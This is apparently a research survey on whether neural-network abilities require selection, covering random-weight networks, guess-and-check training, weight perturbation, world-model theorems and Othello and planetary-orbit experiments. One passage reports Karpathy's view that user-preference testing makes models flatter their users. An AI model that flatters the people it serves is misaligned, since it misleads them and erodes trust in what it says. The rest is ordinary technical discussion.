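A series of AI models has something like heredity. Researchers try changes to a method, measure the results, and build the next model with the changes that worked. Other laboratories copy the best ideas and modify them. This satisfies all three of Lewontin's principles, because methods differ, their differences affect how widely people adopt them, and new methods resemble the ones they came from. It is nearly selection in the narrow sense, except that researchers usually have a reason for the changes they try.

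Better methods account for part of what AI systems can do. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues found a better balance between model size and training data, which let their model beat one four times its size with a similar amount of computation.

Researchers' design choices qualify the empiricist case. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, so the design was selected partly for its success with language. It turned out to suit images and sound as well, which suggests that selection on one task can produce a very general learner.

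A selective process among researchers isn't strictly necessary, since someone could in principle derive a good architecture from theory on the first try. In practice, researchers learn a great deal by experiment. Pope notes that OpenAI used small models to tune the training process for GPT-4 before its single large run.

### Human text

Selection has shaped the training data too. Evolved brains produced the text on the internet, and people chose which of it to revise, copy and preserve. Languages also change as each generation learns them from the last. Karpathy calls language models "ghosts" because they imitate what people have written without having gone through anything like animal evolution. Sutton similarly says that they mimic people, who are the ones with a model of the world.

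A language model therefore depends heavily on evolution, even though evolution never acted on the model. But so does a pocket calculator, and that doesn't show that arithmetic requires natural selection. To show that human material is necessary, someone would have to show that networks can't acquire the same abilities without it.

Neural networks can learn some abilities without data produced by humans. AlphaZero learned Go without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had started with them. Karpathy replies that Go is a small, closed world, and that it's hard to see how to set up anything similar for the messiness of real life. The simulations of newborn chicks are less artificial, since large networks learned shapes from the animals' visual experience without any text. Neither example extends to general reasoning or conversation, where the most capable systems have all learned from human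 writing.

### Does thought need a history?

Some philosophers hold that a state of a brain or a machine can be *about* something only if it has the right kind of history. Ruth Millikan developed the best-known such theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). In her theory, a thing's proper function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why copies of them exist. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so even a heart that has stopped has the function of pumping.

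Millikan then uses functions to explain meaning. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for safety. Most slaps may be false alarms, but beavers still respond because responding sometimes saved them from real danger in the past. On her theory, the slap therefore means danger, and a beaver that slaps with no predator nearby has made a mistake. A theory on which a signal means whatever usually causes it would struggle to explain how most slaps could be wrong.

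The famous difficulty for such theories is Swampman, whom Donald Davidson described in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson argued that it would have no thoughts because it had not learned from the world. It could not recognise his friends, for example, because it had never met them. He did not appeal to its lack of an evolutionary history. Millikan had already argued that a similar double would have no thoughts, because its parts had no history to give them functions.

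Many people find this conclusion hard to believe, since the copy would behave exactly as Davidson did. Defenders of Millikan's theory reply that the theory describes what thoughts are in the actual world, much as chemistry describes what water is, so an imaginary creature can't refute it.

A neural network could also be a Swampman. Someone who drew weights at random might, by extreme luck, get exactly those of a trained language model. The two networks would respond identically to every prompt, and any experiment on their internal activity would give the same results for both. If Millikan is right, the random network's states would represent nothing, but it could still predict, solve problems and choose early words to suit later ones. Her theory is therefore no evidence that a network needs selection to do these things. At most, it shows that we shouldn't describe what an unselected network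 does as thinking.

If thought requires a history, training may provide one. Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning within one lifetime is enough. He held that an internal state gets its meaning when learning gives it control over behaviour *because* of what it indicates. Gradient descent seems to fit this description quite well. In the network that learned to predict Amazon reviews, one unit gained influence over the output because tracking the reviewer's attitude improved the predictions.

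Justin Garson's more general theory of functions (2017) is harder to apply. It requires members of a population to differ in how well they reproduce or how long they last, and it isn't clear that the weights of a single network are a population in this sense.

Even on Dretske's account, we still have to say what the unit represents. It might represent the reviewer's opinion, or only the kind of words likely to come next. Training scored the network on the words alone, but the opinion helps explain why the reviewer chose those words. Sutton's complaint that language models predict what people say rather than what happens raises the same difficulty. Knowing that training is selective doesn't settle what the unit represents, because both descriptions fit the same training history.

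### Could the thesis be false?

Nearly every way of producing a successful network counts as selection in the broad sense, so the claim that cognition needs selection risks being true by definition.

A very simple network makes the problem clear. Suppose that its output is just a weighted sum of its inputs. Gradient descent can find the weights with the smallest squared error in many small steps. But there is also a formula that normally gives the same weights in a single calculation:

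*w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy*

X is a table of the inputs, and y lists the correct outputs. The calculation doesn't vary the weights or score them. If this counts as selection, "selection" means little more than fitting the data. Otherwise, identical structure can arise with or without selection.

Karpathy mentioned a more interesting case in his interview with Patel. Researchers trained a network to continue sequences of points from a straight line, and found signs that it was doing something like gradient descent internally. They also set a network's weights by hand so that it carried out gradient descent. People can therefore design a simple ability to learn into a network. Someone could reply that evolution had shaped the researchers' brains, or that they had borrowed a method which earlier researchers had selected. But that reply applies to anything people make, so a thesis that relies on it is uninformative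 about networks.

One better version of the thesis is that what a system was selected for helps predict what it will be like. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy writes that companies increasingly test versions of a model on different groups of users and favour those that people use more. He calls this "commercial evolution" and thinks it is why models tend to flatter their users. He also thinks that animals face pressure towards general ability because failure at any vital task can kill them, whereas a model that miscounts the letters in a word survives. Researchers can test such claims by changing what they reward and seeing whether the models' behaviour changes with it.

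Another version of the claim is that networks nobody has designed, trained or filtered for success will almost never be able to model the world, plan or communicate, although a network could acquire an ability by luck or by hand. This version would be false if large random networks regularly did these things.

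## What networks can do with random weights

If size alone could produce cognition, a large network with random weights should show some of it. Researchers have tested random networks mostly on simple abilities, such as comparing numbers of dots, adding, or finding an item in a list. Success at these tasks would not show that a random network can plan or hold a conversation, but failure would make that unlikely. Most of the experiments also include some selection, so what they show about size depends on how much selection they include.

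### Random networks compute simple functions

A network with random weights still computes a function from inputs to outputs. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured how complicated that function usually is. They drew the weights at random, fed the network a regular grid of inputs and recorded the outputs. For a network with two inputs, the outputs form a greyscale picture, which might look like a smooth gradient or like static.

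One of their measures splits the picture into waves and takes the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave:

*C = Σ k·a(k) / Σ a(k)*

Here a(k) is the strength of the waves at frequency k. A function with nine parts at frequency 1 and one part at frequency 10 scores 1.9, while equal parts of each score 5.5. Teney and colleagues calculated the same score with polynomials, using their order in place of frequency. They also ran the outputs through a compression program, which needs a smaller dictionary when patterns repeat, and found that the measures agreed closely.

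Networks built from ReLUs scored low almost every time. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its summed input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. These networks can also represent complicated functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights, which random draws almost never produce.

When Teney and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with units that compute a sine or a similar curve, complexity instead rose steeply with larger weights and more layers. For a sine, this is because a weight ten times larger makes the output oscillate ten times as often over the same inputs, whereas doubling the input to a ReLU only doubles its output.

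Two other common components keep functions simple. Layer normalisation rescales the signals in each layer to a standard size, so large weights no longer add complexity. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer and extra depth complicates the function less.

Making the layers wider had no effect on the preference for simple functions, which counts against the view that size is responsible for it. The preference comes from components that engineers chose and kept because networks with them worked well. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise, and it was practically useless even after training with gradient descent.

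The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner needs some preference of this kind. But the preference is not knowledge of anything, and a random network's smooth outputs have no particular connection to what its inputs represent.

### Detectors for numbers and faces

Some units in random networks seem to respond to meaningful features. In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported that untrained vision networks contain units that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. Monkeys that have never learned about numbers have similar neurons. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues found units that respond selectively to faces and showed that an untrained network could use them to detect faces.

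In a network with random weights, a unit can respond most strongly to eight dots by chance. Some units become more active as the number of dots rises, and others become less active. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* summarises the explanation that a unit in a later layer will respond most to a number in the middle if it happens to add up the right combination of both. A layer with tens of thousands of units can contain many such units.

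Researchers may also have overcounted the number-selective units in untrained networks. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applied the usual statistical test to the last convolutional layer of an untrained network. The test classed 12.8% of the units as number-selective, compared with 9.6% after training on object recognition. But the untrained units showed monkey-like response patterns when the test used too few images. With a small sample, a unit can appear to prefer a number because of accidental features of the images showing that number.

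This objection is weaker against tests that use the activity of the whole layer. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, trained a simple classifier to decide from a layer's activity which of two pictures had more dots. The classifier was right 84.5% of the time with an untrained network and 85.4% with one trained on photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

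They then made the task harder by asking which picture had the larger *proportion* of white dots when the other picture had more white dots. For example, 10 white dots out of 20 is a larger number than 8 out of 12, but a smaller proportion. The untrained network's accuracy fell to chance (49.9%), while the trained network's was 60.6%. Young children also perform near chance on a similar task and improve with age. Across 12 architectures, training on photographs made the internal representations of number and proportion more distinct, although nobody had trained the networks on either quantity.

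Untrained networks also do poorly on face tasks beyond detection. *Challenging the Classical View* describes a test in which researchers trained only an output layer on two views of each face, then tested the network on a third. The network classified the expression correctly about 16% of the time, which was close to chance, and identified the person correctly 6% to 14% of the time.

So an untrained network can supply crude information about number, but it doesn't keep that information separate from other things that vary in the picture. Even this crude ability depends on choices people made. Engineers designed the convolutional wiring for images, researchers searched for units that responded as they hoped, and the classifier that compared the dots was trained.

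Random weights can also reflect researchers' choices. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, made their "untrained" network by shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained one, which kept the range of weight sizes that training had produced. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, a follow-up to the face study, drew new weights from a distribution that keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer.

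### Transformers with a random interior

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embedding layers of their transformers and left the layers in between at their random starting weights. The input embedding layer turns each token and its position into a vector, and the output layer turns the results back into tokens.

They used four tasks:

- **Modular addition:** add two numbers and wrap round at 199, as a clock wraps round at 12.
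- **Retrieval:** read up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then give the value that went with one marker.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, digit by digit.
- **Brackets:** decide whether a string of up to 60 brackets is balanced.

All the networks had two interior layers. Width is the length of the vector that represents each token. The accuracies are medians over ten runs.

| Task | Random interior, width 1,024 | Random interior, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
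|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The wide random interior was enough for every task, while the narrow one did badly on three. This is better evidence that size matters than anything from the vision networks. The design mattered too, since a fully trained LSTM of width 1,024 reached only 53% on decimal addition.

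Zhong and Andreas attribute the effect of width to what they call subspace selection. In a wide random network, signals can travel in many directions, and a small set of those directions may happen to carry out something close to the required calculation. Training the embeddings steers the signals into that set. To test this, they trained random transformers to imitate other small random networks. The error rose sharply as the width of the target network went from 12 to 16 to 32, so the method seems to work only for calculations that need few directions.

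Zhong and Andreas understate the role of the encoding when they conclude that a random transformer can already perform tasks such as modular addition and needs only the right encoding. In modular addition, gradient descent found a good part of the solution by arranging the embeddings of the numbers in circles, as it does in fully trained networks. Adding numbers on a circle is a rotation, which wraps round by itself. When Zhong and Andreas left the embeddings random and trained only the output layer, accuracy on new modular sums was 0.4%.

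The method also did poorly when a task required storing a lot of information. Zhong and Andreas trained two-layer networks of width 128 to memorise arbitrary values for 262,144 pairs of numbers. The fully trained network learned 80.5% of the values, and the one with a random interior learned 4.5%. The second network had fewer trainable weights, which explains part of the difference, but it also stored only 0.41 bits in each, compared with 2.88 in the fully trained network.

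Language needs both calculation and memory. On simple children's stories, a fully trained network reached a loss of 1.35, while a network of width 512 with a random interior reached 2.64. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 26% and 7% for the correct next token. The random network had around 10 million trained weights in its embedding layers but did only about as well as a fully trained network of width 32 with 0.7 million. Adding more random layers didn't help. The random network's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, with sentences such as "Max fell down and hurt his knee", but they also included "Max are very bad and Max".

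### Guess and check

Gradient descent still shaped the embeddings in those experiments. Guess and check uses no gradient descent. Researchers draw all the weights at random, test the network on the training data, and start again if it makes a mistake, so the test is the only form of selection.

Suppose the training data are 20 pictures with two possible labels. A function chosen uniformly at random gets each label right with probability 1/2, so it fits all 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a function that fits all 20 would still label only about half of new pictures correctly.

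Random networks can do better because they compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. If one random network in 1,000 computes the correct rule, guess and check needs about 1,000 tries on average, or fewer if a wrong network passes first. A network that is wrong about half of all pictures has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing a 20-picture test. One that is wrong about 10% of pictures has a 12% chance, so excluding it would take more labeled pictures. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the general result that the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the expected number of tries.

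The volume hypothesis extends this idea to explain why trained networks work on new data. It holds that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up much more of the space than those that do badly. If so, almost any method that finds a fit will probably find one that does well on new data, and gradient descent explains little of that success.

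Chiang and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2022, after finding that guess and check did about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that result to unsuitable starting weights. They trained networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 examples. Guess and check averaged 82.8% on new digits, and gradient descent from the original starting weights averaged 83.6%. Those weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network fitted the examples, so training almost stopped. From standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%.

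Gradient descent therefore found unusually good solutions. But 82.8% is still far above the 50% a uniformly random function would achieve, and that advantage came from the architecture.

#### Width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that making a network bigger can make guess and check either fail or work perfectly. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a network multiplies several tables of weights together to reconstruct a table of numbers from incomplete measurements. In their experiments, they gave the network 15 measurements of a table with five rows and five columns. Every row was a multiple of the same row, so nine numbers were enough to determine all 25 entries.

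Their first theorem concerns width, and covers networks whose units treat positive and negative inputs symmetrically:

*P(does well on new data | fits the training data) − P(does well on new data) → 0 as width grows*

Each entry in the final table is a sum of many random terms, and the entries become independent of one another as the network gets wider. In a very wide network, getting the measured entries right therefore provides no information about the rest, so passing the test makes no difference to how the network does on new data. Gradient descent doesn't have this problem, at least in the simplest two-layer case, where an earlier theorem guarantees good results at any width.

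Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random tables together makes every row of the product close to a multiple of the same row, so a deep random network already tends to produce tables of the right kind. Alexander and colleagues proved that the chance that a network that fits its training data does badly on new data shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers.

The second theorem requires the target to have the same simple form that deep networks produce, and it applies only to networks with no non-linear function between layers. Peleg and Hein got different results on images, where width made little difference to guess and check, and depth made it worse. Extra size seems to help when it makes the network's typical functions more like the task, which is not guaranteed.

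#### More data, and stricter selection

In June 2026, Pakman and colleagues reported that the result also depends on the amount of training data. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues, whose study supported the volume hypothesis, had used many more. Pakman and colleagues tested training sets between these sizes, using pictures from ten categories and networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1.

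Guess and check would be hopeless here, since a uniformly random function fits 600 ten-way labels with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. The study instead used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and is steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. How strongly the walk must be steered to visit all combinations about equally often gives an estimate of how many networks have each one. The longest run took 645 hours.

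For their basic network, the accuracies on new pictures were as follows:

| Pictures | Training examples | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
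| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap usually narrowed with more data, though for a deeper network on digits it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. The networks were small and used an unusual kind of weight, so the trend may not hold for large modern networks.

The narrowing gap makes gradient descent look less special, but it does not support the idea that networks can do without selection. Every additional label rules out more networks, so fitting 600 examples is a far stricter test than fitting 30. A random network that fits 600 has been selected in the wide sense, and no physical search by pure guessing could be expected to find it.

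### Random changes to a trained network

Guessing becomes practical after pretraining. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, a paper from March of that year, took language models that had already been through pretraining and added a small random number to every weight:

*θ′ = θ + σε*

θ is the full set of trained weights, ε is random noise, and σ sets the size of the change. They measured how often such a change improved a model's score on a task by at least a given amount. In models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, larger models improved more often.

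Gan and Isola say that good solutions are so rare near a small model's weights that finding them takes a method such as gradient descent. A large model's weights are surrounded by many good solutions, which they call a "thicket". Most of these solutions are specialized, so a change that helps with arithmetic may make the model worse at chemistry.

A training method based on this finding makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, scores them on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50 and has those vote on each answer. With the same amount of computation for training, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods, but each answer takes more computation because all 50 copies have to run.

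Some of the improvement was superficial. On school mathematics problems, one model with 3 billion weights gained 19.0 points from answers it had already worked out but put in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had previously got wrong.

Their comparison with untrained models is the most direct evidence about size. When they applied the same method to models without pretraining, performance stayed near zero at every size they tried. In a smaller experiment, they trained networks to continue curves. Random changes to an untrained network barely affected its predictions, whereas random changes to a network trained on many kinds of curve produced many different plausible continuations.

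#### Do the thickets contain experts?

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues argued that the gains do not require experts hidden among the nearby weights. They reproduced the improvements, then got similar ones without changing any weights. A language model scores every possible token before picking one. They made each version of the model by adding a different set of random numbers to these scores and keeping that set fixed for every question, so each version consistently favored some tokens over others. They again kept the versions that did best on a small set of examples and combined their answers by vote.

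A model with 7 billion weights scored 63.3% by itself on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Altering its weights raised this to 74.7%, and altering only the token scores raised it to 81.3%. Both methods used the same number of versions, and they usually had similar scores on other reasoning tasks.

Their explanation is that random changes produce varied answers, and that selection and voting make use of this variety. Voting helps because correct answers agree, while mistakes are more likely to differ. Dufour and colleagues also had the original model answer the mathematics problems repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, and took the most common answer, which scored 77.7% without any selection among versions. Weaker models benefited more from selection, because too many of their unfiltered answers were wrong.

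A higher score did not always mean greater skill. In classifying chemical reactions, one small model's score rose to 24.9%, but its altered copies gave the most common category for 76% of the test questions. Giving that category every time would have scored 31.9%.

Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure among the nearby weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion weights. But their results show that Gan and Isola's improvements are weak evidence for such structure. Under either explanation of the improvements, random changes make better use of a model that pretraining has already built, and someone still has to score the results unless voting is enough.

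*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives a third explanation, that a random change sometimes pushes the model into using an ability it already has. The paper shows that such a push can be very simple. Adding one learned vector to each layer, identical for every input, raised average accuracy on 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, about what a standard retraining method achieved with far more adjustable numbers.

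They also applied this method to copies of a 7-billion-weight model saved at different stages of pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, the added vectors raised the model's accuracy at classifying text from 57% to 86%. But on science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until it had trained on 105 billion tokens. The model was the same size throughout, so the difference came from training.

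## Do trained networks form world models?

Random networks can do a few simple things, but most of what large models can do comes from training. Training might build a world model, which lets a network predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. Some researchers have tried to prove that every sufficiently capable agent must have a world model. Others have trained networks on board games, planetary orbits or video and looked for world models inside them.

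### The good regulator theorem

The oldest proof of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator whose responses to a system make the outcome as predictable as possible. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary, and the hunter's brain has to compensate so that the shot always hits.

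Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. Its action is therefore a function of the system's state, and they called this a model of the system. They concluded that the brain must model its environment insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently.

This is a very weak sense of "model", because a regulator that did the same thing in every state would also qualify. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth adds that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to infer it.

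In Wentworth's own version, the regulator receives information in two parts, and the second determines which of many tasks it faces. It therefore has to store anything from the first part that might matter for any of the tasks. If it stores no more than it needs, and the tasks are varied enough, its memory must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the states the system could be in, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a model.

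Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a weaker claim that covers every good regulator. If an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But these beliefs depend partly on how the observer interprets the agent, and they may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why some simple artificial agents do their jobs with no apparent model.

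### What a general agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents that succeed at a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent agents could do without internal representations because the world is its own best model.

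Their environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s′* with a fixed probability P. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. Two numbers describe how capable it is:

- **Goal depth** (n) is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine or find an engineer.
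- **The regret bound** (δ) limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance that any agent could have.

The theorem is that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can estimate each probability P with an error of at most

*√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))*

The estimate gets better as the agent handles longer goals or comes closer to the best possible performance.

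The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp 30% of the time. We ask the agent to press it 100 times and give it two ways to succeed: the lamp lights at most r times, or it lights more than r times. The agent must commit to one with its first action. An ideal agent will choose "more than r" when r is below 30, and "at most r" when r is 30 or higher. By repeating the question with different values of r, we can find where the agent's choice switches and infer the probability from that.

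An imperfect agent can choose wrongly only when the two options have similar chances of success. With δ = 0.5, it must choose "more than r" for every r up to 27 and "at most r" for every r from 32 up. The first action, the presses and their outcomes add up to 201 sub-goals, and for that number the formula limits the error in the estimated probability to about 0.065.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, so we can't infer definite probabilities from its choices. Even an agent that plans further ahead may know little about very rare events.

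The method was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Average performance and hidden states

The 2025 theorem covers only agents that see everything and never choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions and reduced the number of goals the agent has to be good at. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below 0.5. This makes sense because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, even if it knew nothing about the lamp.

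*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, March 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average. Each test is a bet on whether some event will follow a series of actions. If the event has an 80% chance, betting on it wins 80% of the time and betting against it wins 20%, so the wrong bet falls 75% short of the best. An agent that falls only 3% short on average across such bets can therefore make the wrong one at most 4% of the time.

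The same reasoning shows why an agent that can't see the whole situation needs memory. Suppose two corridors end at identical doors, one of which leads outside 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the agent's memory is the same in both corridors, it will bet the same way at both doors. If it reaches each door equally often, it will do at least 37.5% worse on average than the best possible agent.

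One bet shows only whether the agent treats an event as more likely than not. Nayebi recovers the actual probability by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. The proof still applies only to events that the tests cover, because an agent doesn't have to distinguish between situations if the difference never affects its tasks.

Nayebi calls these results selection theorems, but they describe a finished agent and do not assume that selection produced it. Richens and colleagues write that a capable agent must have *learned* its model, but their proof would apply equally to an agent that inherited the model or acquired it by luck. The theorems therefore show that competence implies structure, but not that the structure must exist before learning.

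They do suggest that evolution and gradient descent must arrive at some of the same information to produce capable agents. Nayebi proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers more than it needs, their memories must encode the same distinctions. The memories could still encode them very differently.

The theorems also put few constraints on how a network represents a world model internally. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy Richens and colleagues' theorem, because anyone could recover the probabilities from it. To test the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity.

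### A network that learned Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind, in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

The researchers gave a transformer only lists of moves, with one token for each square a player could choose. It had no information about which squares were next to each other, or even that there was a board. Starting from random weights, it learned to predict the next move in 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves.

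In new games, the trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It could not have done this just by memorising games. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%.

The researchers looked for a representation of the board using probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Each probe classified one square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes on the same layer of an untrained network. Random weights therefore preserved some information about the moves, but the network needed training to work out the board.

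A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which suggests that it used its representation of the board to predict moves.

The experimenters had to alter several layers in turn, because later layers partly restored the original board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that this doesn't quite fit their own definition, which calls for a change at a single stage of the computation. They compare the network's activity to scratch paper on which successive layers gradually fill in the board while using what is already there.

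#### Later tests

The original probes had to be non-linear, since linear ones were wrong more than 20% of the time. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that this was because the network represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes work well with these labels. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes how pushing the network's activity in one direction can make it treat an empty square as occupied and change its predicted moves accordingly.

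*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found linear representations of the board even in a one-layer transformer with one attention head. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the interventions in transformers trained on more than one version of the rules. A probe fitted to one version could often alter the board in another version about as well as that version's own probe.

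Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello games. When trained on the full set of computer-generated games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With only 20,000 games, models that started from random weights had error rates between 24% and 38%. Larger models did better. When the models produced two moves in a row, they made errors about 3% to 6% of the time, even with all the data.

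Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal activity without probes and found that different models represented the game in similar ways. This makes it less likely that the probes created the structure they seemed to detect.

Models pretrained on language usually did worse than models that started from random weights. After training on 2,000 computer-generated games, GPT-2 predicted illegal moves 74% of the time if it had been pretrained on language and 49% of the time if it had not. So structure inherited from an unrelated task can hinder learning.

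The Othello experiments are strong evidence against the claim that structure specific to an ability must precede learning. Nobody built a representation of the board into the network, yet it learned one that affected its predictions. But the game has simple rules and no hidden information, and the network saw far more games than any person could play.

### Does the network rely on its model?

A network might represent the board but not use that representation when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this, the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They train a network a little further on a small, artificial task whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, then see how it generalises. If the network generalises from that state, it should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state.

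Researchers tested a transformer trained on Othello by giving each board a random label of 0 or 1 and training the network further on 100 labelled examples. They measured how consistently it gave the same label to different move orders that reach the same board, and how well it distinguished different boards. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. The transformer scored 0.70 for consistency and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not given the network a useful bias towards relying on the board.

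The networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. This is a reasonable shortcut for a network that had previously been trained only to predict moves.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The first Othello probes showed that information about the board was available and affected move predictions. Vafa and colleagues showed that a network does not necessarily use that information when it learns a new task from only a few examples. During further training, it may use whatever features fit those examples most easily.

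#### Planets and forces

Their main experiment concerned planets. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to many other problems:

*F = G·m₁m₂ / r²*

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

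Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions (20 billion tokens). Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system and trained it to predict the force at the rest.

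Its predictions were poor. A very simple method given the planets' true relative positions, velocities and masses did well with the same examples, so the task was possible.

The researchers next trained the transformer on forces from thousands of solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. One result was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which makes no physical sense and ignores distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, but it found Newton's law every time when given the simple method's predictions.

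The transformer had therefore learned to predict orbits without learning anything it could readily turn into a law of gravity. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees only that a capable agent has accurate information about what will happen next. An accurate predictor of orbits has that information whether or not it represents forces.

### Which biases lead to Newton?

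Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in their reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), that the transformer had lacked suitable inductive biases, and they added three.

The first was **spatial smoothness**. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. These tokens started with unrelated random codes, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, it had learned only a blurred map, in which a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues found that using fewer intervals gave a better map, and that supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoided the problem.

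In a simpler test with points on a sine wave, making each token's code longer than about eight numbers hardly improved the map. In a version with 7,000 intervals, lengthening the code from 32 to 768 numbers made little difference and may have made the map worse. Cutting the number of intervals to 128 helped dramatically.

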